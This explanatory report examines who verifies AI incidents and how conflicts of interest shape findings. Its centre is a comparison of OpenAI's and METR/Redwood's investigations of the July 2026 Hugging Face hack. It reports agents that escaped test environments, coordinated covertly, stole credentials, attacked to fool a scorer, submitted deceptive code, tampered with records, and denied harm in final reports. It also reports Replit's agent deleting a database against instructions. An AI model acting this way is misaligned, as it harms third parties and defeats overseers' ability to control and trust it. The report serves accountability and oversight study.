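# Who should verify reported AI incidents, and how conflicts of interest distort the findings

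## What verifying an AI incident involves, and who does it now

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly caused it, or acted seriously outside its permitted bounds. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the user had told it many times to change nothing without permission. (An agent is a program in which a language model decides which software tools to use and acts on the results.) Verification means checking whether a reported incident happened, whether an AI system caused it, and how serious it was. An investigation examines the causes more fully and may recommend changes. The company that built or ran the system does most of this work because it holds the records. Journalists, public databases and university researchers check some cases from outside, and a few governments have begun to require reports.

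Regulators and researchers disagree about which events count as AI incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that they differ on near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, counts only events that led to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident an "AI hazard". An agent that breaks out of a test environment and damages nothing can therefore be an incident by one definition and a hazard by the other. The wider definition suits verification better because a near miss can expose the same fault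 as a disaster.

### Five questions for a verifier

A complete account of an incident answers five questions, each of which needs its own evidence: did the event happen, did an AI system cause it, why, how serious was it, and did the remedy work?

Whether the event happened is often the easiest question to settle, provided that the verifier inspects the files or accounts concerned and does not rely on the agent's report. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt reported incidents offline and ran current models through them. In 77 of the 136 sessions in which Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did harm, its final message omitted or denied the harm. The same was true of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna in 18 of 49 harmful sessions. The researchers therefore used ordinary code to check the state of the system after each session.

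Attributing an incident to an AI system is harder, because people and conventional software work on the same files. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) sorts 487 public records by the part the AI system played. In 380 an agent acted, in 69 the AI system was the target of someone else's action, and in 36 a person acted on what the system had produced. The curators marked the causal role as debatable in 113 records, nearly a quarter of the total.

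Knowing why an incident happened matters most for preventing another. A deleted database could result from a careless model, excessive permissions or a misunderstood task, and each has a different fix. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes into three groups. System factors come from training and design, contextual factors come from the task, tools and information the agent encounters, and cognitive errors are the agent's failures of observation, understanding, decision or execution. To tell these apart, an investigator needs logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Even full access may leave the cause uncertain. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could offer only a hypothesis about which training changes had combined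 to cause this.

Severity depends first on whether anyone was harmed. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a user's data. Kumar and colleagues class this as a demonstrated capability because nobody had documented harm to a customer, whereas the Replit deletion destroyed real data. They count realised harm in 184 of the 487 records, or 38%. That share depends on which events people disclose, so it can't be used to estimate how dangerous agents are.

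Verifiers can easily neglect to check whether a fix works, and a plausible one may fail. Wang and colleagues tested defences such as lists of permitted actions and spending caps. With these in place, agents running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in 5 of 144 sessions. When the researchers changed the form of the harmful action so that the check no longer detected it, the agents caused harm in 30 of 69 sessions. A company that ran only the original test could have declared the problem solved.

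### When the report is wrong

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had wiped a finished season of the reality series *The Challenge Sverige* a month before its premiere. According to the report, the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the edited programmes. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, repeated the claim that morning on the news site Omni, under a headline that presented the agent's role as fact, though the article itself was more careful. The broadcaster, TV4, had confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing of any AI involvement. By the afternoon Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the claim as disputed, while the technology site Tom's Hardware ran a headline about an "unsupervised AI agent".

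*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported on 19 October that TV4 had since investigated the loss and found human error, with no AI involved. TV4's programme director told *Aftonbladet* that a backup had failed. The headlines had correctly reported the loss but wrongly blamed AI. Editors had to recut the season, and the launch slipped into 2027.

Wang and colleagues collected 253 incident records and cite this case as one of only two (under 1%) that conflicted with their sources. They confirmed 168 records as written and another 76 (30%) after correcting a detail, usually a number, a date or the name of a model. Seven remained unconfirmed.

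These figures probably make the reports look more accurate than a full inquiry would. The verifier in the study was an AI agent, which compared each record with the most detailed source it could open, often the company's own account of the failure. A match shows that the record repeats the source faithfully, but the source may be mistaken or self-serving. The Swedish correction has the same weakness, because it came from the programme's broadcaster, which had an interest in how the story ended. It also contradicted unnamed people whose evidence the public never saw.

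### How public databases check their entries

Public incident databases collect reports of alleged harm, mostly from the press and company disclosures. The OECD's monitor scans reputable news media, and the AI Incident Database also accepts submissions from the public. Neither method involves investigating what happened.

The Agent Incident Registry documents its checks in unusual detail, so it gives a fair idea of what a careful catalogue can do. Its curators searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and news reports, and gathered 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left the registry's 487 records. Each record needed at least one source the curators could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation establishing the event. They held back 52 leads that lacked such support. A second person reviewed every record but could see the existing labels, so Kumar and colleagues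 do not describe the review as independent. They also say that a record that meets their rules has support in a source but is not proven.

The databases mostly lack logs. Ezell and colleagues point out that contributions are voluntary and usually omit sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. Wang and colleagues found that public reports seldom include even the model's version, its standing instructions or the conversation before the harmful step. They could not reproduce 51 reported claims in their main tests. In 11 of these cases, the report had left out a necessary detail about the product, so the failed replication cannot show that the report was false.

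### What companies must report, and how fast

Three laws set deadlines for reporting AI incidents to a public authority, and only California's is fully in operation in December 2026.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | "Serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | Rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
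| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same definition as California's | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, it postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as certain systems used in employment or law enforcement, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI systems inside products that already fall under EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the
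delayed provisions as Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, of the Act. Article 73 is outside those sections, but its duties to report and investigate fall on providers of high-risk systems, a category that Chapter III defines. Article 73 will therefore probably have little practical effect until the postponed rules apply. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also gives the EU's AI Office sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the Office will receive serious incident reports.

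California's law covers frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones, and its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It has four branches:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which a California Assembly analysis of the bill put at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage;
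- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's deception of its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Only the deception branch can apply before anyone is harmed. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover the July 2026 hack in which OpenAI models that had escaped from testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

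New York opened a portal in November where large developers can register with the state, but the reporting section of its RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that Illinois has its own law, which starts in 2027.

None of this brings in an outside investigator. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The reasonable-belief trigger makes it harder to delay a report by putting off a formal decision. Still, the company is the one that notices the event, decides whether it meets the definition and writes the first description. It may not notice the event at all. Sidhu and colleagues cite a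 study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

The authorities that receive the reports have a limited task. A New York report must contain the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, but it need not include logs. The state office must review what developers submit and may review reports from the public, but the reports are exempt from New York's public-records law. The office will publish anonymised totals each year from 2028. California will do the same from 2027, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), and its attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for false or misleading statements, which gives companies a reason to be truthful. Outsiders will see the totals but will have no means of checking a particular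 incident.

### Conflict of interest, capture and the parts of independence

A company that describes its own incident has a conflict of interest, meaning a stake, financial or otherwise, that could sway an investigator's judgment, whether or not it does. Outside investigators can have one too. An expert from a rival firm may gain from a harsh finding, and a university researcher may hope to keep access to a company's models. Capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve those it oversees. An observer can often spot a conflict of interest before an inquiry begins by asking who employs the investigator. Capture is harder to detect because it shows in a pattern of decisions over years, and any one lenient finding may have been correct.

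The word "independent" is imprecise because an investigator can be free of the company in one respect and dependent on it in another. It helps to break independence into five parts and check each separately.

A company that chooses its investigator can pass over known critics, and so influence the findings without ever asking the investigator for a favour. If the company also pays the investigator, the hope of another contract is a reason to be lenient. Whoever sets the scope can decide the result in advance. For example, an inquiry into whether an agent broke its instructions may never examine who gave it the password to the live database. Control of evidence matters especially with AI agents, because the developer or the customer holds the activity logs, and an outsider who receives a selection cannot easily tell what is missing. Whoever controls publication decides whether anyone else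 learns the findings, how soon, and with which passages removed.

An inquiry that a company runs on itself has none of the five. TV4 ran this kind of inquiry, and its findings may well have been right, since the broadcaster and its producer were best placed to find out who had touched the server. Wang and colleagues worked independently, choosing their own incidents, designing their own tests and publishing the results, but they concede that "a replication cannot see the company's logs". Much of the disagreement over who should verify AI incidents comes from the difficulty of getting both the independence that makes a finding easier to trust and the evidence to support it.

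### The competing models

In a self-investigation, the company that built or operated the AI system examines the incident. An industry panel is a standing body that includes experts employed by companies in the industry it reviews. Academic and nonprofit researchers can work from public evidence or carry out an invited investigation, in which the company chooses the outsiders and sets the terms of their access. An independent agency is a public body that has legal powers to investigate and answers to neither the companies nor their regulator. A split arrangement divides the work. For example, the company may collect the evidence while people with no stake in the result judge it.

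## The Hugging Face hack of July 2026: one incident, two investigations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two reports came out on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one and engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to check some of its findings. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, wrote the other after OpenAI invited them to investigate at its offices. Because the two reports overlap, comparing them shows what OpenAI left out of its own investigation and how much the outsiders could add while working on its terms.

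### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

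ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs have no solution that uses the specified weakness. Agents given these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI says in its own technical report that the agents ran code on 41 units of the system that serves Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

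Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert on OpenAI's network led its staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July. Hugging Face published a technical account from its own records on 29 July, so OpenAI was never the only source for the basic facts. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's network, only OpenAI would have had records of the attack.

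### OpenAI's account of itself

OpenAI's report runs to 37 pages and covers early May to late July, a much longer period than the outside researchers could examine. It includes several facts that embarrass the company. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were passing messages through the package store, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. OpenAI took the store offline, made repairs and, on 7 July, resumed the hacking tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

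OpenAI explains what the agents did more fully than why its staff let the tests continue. It concedes that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and says that its incident-response leaders did not recognise the significance of the message board at the time. A separate review of its procedures is still under way, it says. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI had mostly confirmed known facts and reflected little on its decisions and safety culture. OpenAI's technical evidence is also thin in places. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had left out the exact instructions it gave the agents and printed no code, whereas Hugging Face had published specific lines of code and evidence from its systems.

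CrowdStrike's role is hard to assess. OpenAI says it engaged outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, "to validate key findings" and to suggest improvements. A reader can't tell from that phrase which findings CrowdStrike checked, which records it checked them against, or whether it disputed any. OpenAI also says it retained the firm to assist its outside lawyers, whose duty is to protect their client. CrowdStrike's involvement is some reason to trust the technical sequence of events, but it can't establish whether OpenAI judged its own conduct fairly.

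### The terms of the outside inquiry

The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who worked as a METR contractor. They spent six days on site over three visits. The table shows the inquiry's score on each of the five parts of independence.

| Part of independence | Terms | Independent of OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of investigator | OpenAI invited the researchers | No |
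| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 of free computing credits | Mostly |
| Scope | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed on seven questions | Partly |
| Evidence | OpenAI held the records and supplied about 1,300 transcripts; no access to the main model | Weakly at first, more by the third visit |
| Publication | The researchers wrote the report; OpenAI could remove non-public information | Partly |

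METR's policy is to take no payment from a company for an assessment of this kind. The credits covered the cost of running an OpenAI model to analyse the evidence and added nothing to anyone's salary. They did make the inquiry depend on OpenAI in a practical way, because the company also controlled how fast the researchers could use the model. It raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

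The scope ran from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the evidence came from 7 July or later. OpenAI says it chose 26 June because an agent first gained administrator access to the package store that day, and 13 July because serious attacks on Hugging Face ended then. The researchers' evidence supports the end date, but checking the start date was outside their remit. Six of the seven questions closely resembled ones METR had proposed in a July post on how to investigate such incidents. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour. That question was reasonable, given the impossible tasks, but it was also the one most likely to spread responsibility beyond OpenAI.

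The agreement excluded how training had produced the agents' behaviour, whether similar incidents formed a pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, OpenAI's handling of the incident and its planned fixes. The researchers could therefore establish that the event had happened and that AI agents had caused it, but they could only partly explain why and could not judge the planned fixes.

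They also could not run the unreleased model. They could read what the agents had written before acting, but they could not test whether the agents would still attack if given different instructions or a different task. OpenAI says that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and barred its own researchers from using it, which was a sensible precaution with a model that had just hacked another company.

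OpenAI controlled the publication of any non-public information except the inquiry's general scope and terms. The researchers' private report contained more than 100 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The published report opens with a statement that, apart from cuts noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, so readers at least know that the researchers had the chance to object.

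The researchers revised the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their drafts in response to four rounds of comments from OpenAI. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it. OpenAI could therefore use their findings in a report they could not correct.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit to a conflict of interest. METR depends on good working relations with AI companies, and the researchers knew that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They write that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

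The admission shows that a company can influence an inquiry without paying a fee or making a threat. The researchers do not say which decisions were affected, so readers cannot tell how much the report changed. Its tone and emphasis are more likely to have been distorted than its counts of agents and messages, which OpenAI's staff could check. Mowshowitz still found the report far more alarming than OpenAI's. That is evidence against a whitewash, though outsiders cannot compare the report with the one the same researchers would have written if they had nothing to lose.

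### How wider data changed the findings

On their first visit, from the evening of 29 July to 31 July, the researchers began with about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the message board. Each transcript records one agent's run, including its actions and the reasoning it wrote before them. The researchers asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and, late on the final day, a full copy of the board, which had about 1.2 million entries. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their first draft, the researchers said they could not draw confident conclusions.

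On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of records, but offered to continue without them if the report described the gap. OpenAI chose to continue without them, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble everything.

The researchers could measure how much was missing from the transcripts because the message board was a second record of the same events. During or just after their second visit, on 5 and 6 August, they took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers found the agent for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the attack activity.

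OpenAI then invited the researchers back for 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. A plain text search for traces of the message board had picked these out, so the selection no longer depended on anyone's judgment of what was relevant. The researchers repeated their test and matched 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them. They believe they also found the agents behind another six. By their estimate, the final set covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board in the week from 7 July. Some of the rest disappeared when agents' computing environments restarted, and some transcripts seemed to stop early. Agents had also tampered with some of the records, and the researchers could not rule out cases they had missed.

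The wider data changed the story as well as adding detail. After two visits the researchers still did not know how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was. The term "PHASEONE" recurred on the board, and they had assumed it was a stage in some large project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, which had sent hundreds of assignments to others. Greenblatt later wrote that the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" on that visit (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

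The published findings also corrected the public account of the agents' motive. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* acknowledges that the newsletter had wrongly reported since July that the agents wanted the answer key to their test. The agents had already worked out how to generate the answers before the attack began. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each answer, and most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check.

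OpenAI's narrative of the intrusion, published the same day, instead emphasizes that agents inferred Hugging Face might host "solutions relevant to their assigned evaluation tasks". The two motives call for different fixes. Protecting the answers better would stop an agent that wants to copy them, but it would do little about agents that already have the answers and are trying to hide how they got them.

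The evidence for the scorer motive is good, though less clear-cut than the headlines suggested. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, but 89 also showed interest in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60. An AI model classified the agents, and the researchers did not have time to check its classifications in detail.

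### An OpenAI model as the analyst

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Three people could not have read them all in six days, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had powered about 5% of the attackers. The researchers checked samples by hand and read many messages and selected parts of transcripts themselves. But the analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the researchers say that in practice they had to defer substantially to those agents.

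Some of the output was wrong. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure for an early draft, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, Greenblatt described the AI's analysis as often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

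Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could lead it to understate misconduct. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it replied that the first might have overstated the seriousness of the behaviour, since other agents on the message board had approved it.

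The researchers could not rule out deliberate deception either. They did not notice Sol lying in its analysis, but were not confident they would have caught it. During the attack, Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it recognised as unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have encouraged more of it.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The figure of about 1,200 agents on the message board fits the number of transcripts found by the plain text search, which required no AI judgment. The finding that agents rarely tried to hide from humans is much less secure, because it depends on Sol having noticed and reported such attempts. OpenAI's researchers said their own search for severe deception had found nothing notable, but that search was unfinished.

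Using a rival company's model would have removed the worry that the analyst had taken part in the attack, but it would presumably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, could have worked on OpenAI's own machines, although it might have made more mistakes. Even using a second model only to recheck samples would have given the researchers something to compare with Sol's judgments.

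Several journalists saw a wider problem in this dependence. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, noted the cost of the credits and the researchers' own warning that relying on AI could weaken their work. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, argued that the idea of using friendly AI against rogue AI had proved inadequate when tested in the incident. Kahn pointed out that the same weakness threatens OpenAI's planned remedy, which relies partly on AI models to monitor the written reasoning of other models. Wijk and colleagues do not claim their method was sound enough for an incident of this size, but say that an inquiry in the time available would have been completely infeasible without it.

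### Criticism and defence

Jackson and Ford, writing in the newsletter *Transformer* the day after publication, criticised the arrangement but praised the researchers. They wrote that OpenAI "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". They accepted that the limits on scope might be justified, but objected to leaving that decision to the company that had built the model and let it escape. Kahn reports that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, compared the case to an air crash, arguing that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted an investigation in this way. Kahn concluded that a regulator should have the power to compel companies to hand over evidence.

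The restriction on dates was a serious limitation because the outside researchers could not examine what happened after 13 July. The agents then turned further against OpenAI's own systems, and by 19 July they had gained administrator control of a computing cluster. For this period, the public has to rely on OpenAI's account, with whatever checking CrowdStrike did. Platformer quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argued that the public evidence did not rule out that agents had set up lasting hidden copies of themselves inside the company, though he doubted that they had. An independent inquiry into those six days could have examined that question directly, and the question arguably matters more to public safety than why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

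In OpenAI's defence, no law required it to publish this much. The hack fell outside California's reporting rules, and OpenAI could have released only its own report. Instead it shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, which AI companies usually keep secret. It also let the researchers question nine of its staff in some depth. Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent for outside investigation of such incidents.

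OpenAI's conduct in mid-August supports the defence. The researchers had a draft ready, in which they acknowledged that they had relied on a minority of the evidence. OpenAI could have let them publish it, but instead it confirmed the gap, supplied the missing transcripts and accepted a final report that showed more cooperation and deception among its agents than earlier versions had. A company interested only in limiting the damage would probably have stopped after the second visit.

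That decision was voluntary, however, and another company could decide differently after the next incident. Cotra, who had benefited from OpenAI's openness, wrote after publication that the public should not have to rely on companies to invite investigators or share data. OpenAI can deserve credit for opening its records and still have had too much control over who saw them.

The precedent has had some effect. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, to carry out evaluations inside the company. The agreements show that the future invitations METR's researchers worried about in August were a real prospect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September.

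## The case for letting the developer investigate itself

OpenAI's control over its records limited what outsiders could learn about the July hack, but that control is also a good reason to leave investigations to the developer. A developer already has the logs, the model and the people who trained it, so it can start without negotiating for access. OpenAI announced its agents' part in the hack two days after an alert exposed it, while the outside researchers waited until mid-August for an adequate set of transcripts.

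Speed matters most while an incident is still under way. An agent with stolen passwords can do more damage within the hour, so someone has to cancel the passwords, stop the agent and copy the records before its computing environment restarts and erases them. Only people with control of the system can do this. They can also rerun the model with different instructions to see what triggered the behaviour. If they find a missing permission check, they can add it the same day, whereas an outside investigator can only recommend that the company add it.

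Privacy is another argument for keeping the investigation internal. Logs of agents' activity may contain customers' conversations, working passwords and instructions for a successful attack, and each additional reader could leak them.

A developer may also be more candid when it investigates itself. Many software companies write "blameless postmortems", which describe what went wrong without naming a culprit, on the theory that engineers admit mistakes more readily when nobody will punish them. The same could hold for companies. A firm that expects regulators or plaintiffs to use its findings will let its lawyers choose the words, but one that investigates for its own benefit can say plainly that its staff misread an alarm. OpenAI's August report contained admissions of this kind.

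But this argument applies mostly to the findings a company uses internally. A developer needs to know the true cause of an incident to prevent another one, but it may also benefit if everyone else believes the cause was less serious. Self-investigation can therefore work well inside a company even when the company's public account is misleading.

### What European law expects of the developer

The EU has made self-investigation the legal default for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider (roughly, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) must report a serious incident and then investigate it without delay. The investigation must include a risk assessment and corrective action. The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This requirement addresses a drawback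 of self-investigation, which is that an engineer who fixes a fault quickly may destroy the evidence of it.

On one reading, the provider must report the incident and investigate it but need not report the results, because the article does not expressly require it to send its findings to anyone. On the opposing reading, it must share them, because it has to follow an incomplete first report with a complete one and cooperate with the authorities during the investigation. A report that left out a known cause would hardly be complete. The second reading seems better, but it helps a regulator little unless the regulator thinks to ask for the findings and can understand them.

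The developer also has some influence over whether the duty applies at all. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones, and that the classification depends partly on the use the provider intends. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines that would limit this influence. A general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the rest of the material showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

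Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty, which the postponement of the high-risk rules did not affect. They must document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office. A Code of Practice explains how to comply and lists a root-cause analysis among the things to report. The Code is voluntary, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the Act. They also argue that governments struggle to pay for the deep technical expertise needed to oversee agents. If they are right, European officials will spend the next few years mainly reading companies' accounts of their own failures. Drug makers have a comparable duty to collect and report the side effects of their own products.

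### The White House accord

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 73. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short voluntary agreement. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

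1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including the risk that it hacks other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

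Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. It created no new legal requirements but left open the possibility that the measures could later become law. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but named no members.

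The accord does less for incident verification than its reference to independent auditors suggests. Checking whether a monitoring system works is a different job from finding out why a particular agent escaped. An auditor could approve a sound system in March and never hear about an incident the system missed in April. The findings also go to the company's board, and none of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, includes a duty to publish the findings or send them to the government.

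A team that did not build the controls and a committee of the board could still improve self-investigation. The team has less reason to defend the controls, and the committee can overrule a manager who wants to keep a product on schedule. How much the committee helps depends on whether directors learn about incidents from anyone other than the managers they supervise.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

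The number of reported incidents considerably strengthens the practical case for self-investigation. Three days before the signing, Mills (2026), in *Scoop* on the news site Axios, cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which frontier models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The models had got around safeguards, set up message boards, escaped from test environments, hijacked websites or tried to avoid monitoring. Some attempts had failed. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm, and the sources said the total could grow well beyond tens of thousands.

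The number is less alarming than it first looks because many of the incidents came from tests in which the companies were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment, but the task was impossible to complete without escaping. Developers carry out at least hundreds of thousands of test runs, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a long list. The number still isn't reassuring, because it also includes real events. Mills mentions disclosures that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website.

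No outside body could investigate all of these one at a time. The inquiry into the Hugging Face hack took three researchers six days on site, or 18 days of work, not counting the writing. Ten thousand inquiries of that size would take one person more than 800 years. Most of the incidents need only a few minutes' attention, but someone has to look at each one to identify those that need more. In practice, the developer's staff, or software they have chosen, will do this.

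Even the companies were struggling. Altman said OpenAI's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked", and the company paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Anthropic commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine its models' behaviour.

Whoever sorts the incidents also decides which ones anyone else hears about. When OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the ExploitGym run in June, nobody outside the company could challenge that decision. A developer can sort incidents without its decisions being final. If it kept every record and let outsiders draw a random sample from the incidents it had dismissed as trivial, they could estimate how often it was wrong. They would need to read hundreds of cases, which is feasible.

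### What Cruise left out

A company can investigate itself, find the facts and still mislead the authorities, as the robotaxi company Cruise did after a crash in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

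Cruise had the car's video and sensor records, and its staff understood within hours what had happened. The next day its representatives met federal and state regulators. They played or tried to play a video of the crash, but did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, also left it out. The company told journalists that the car had braked hard to lessen the impact. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned about the dragging from another government agency.

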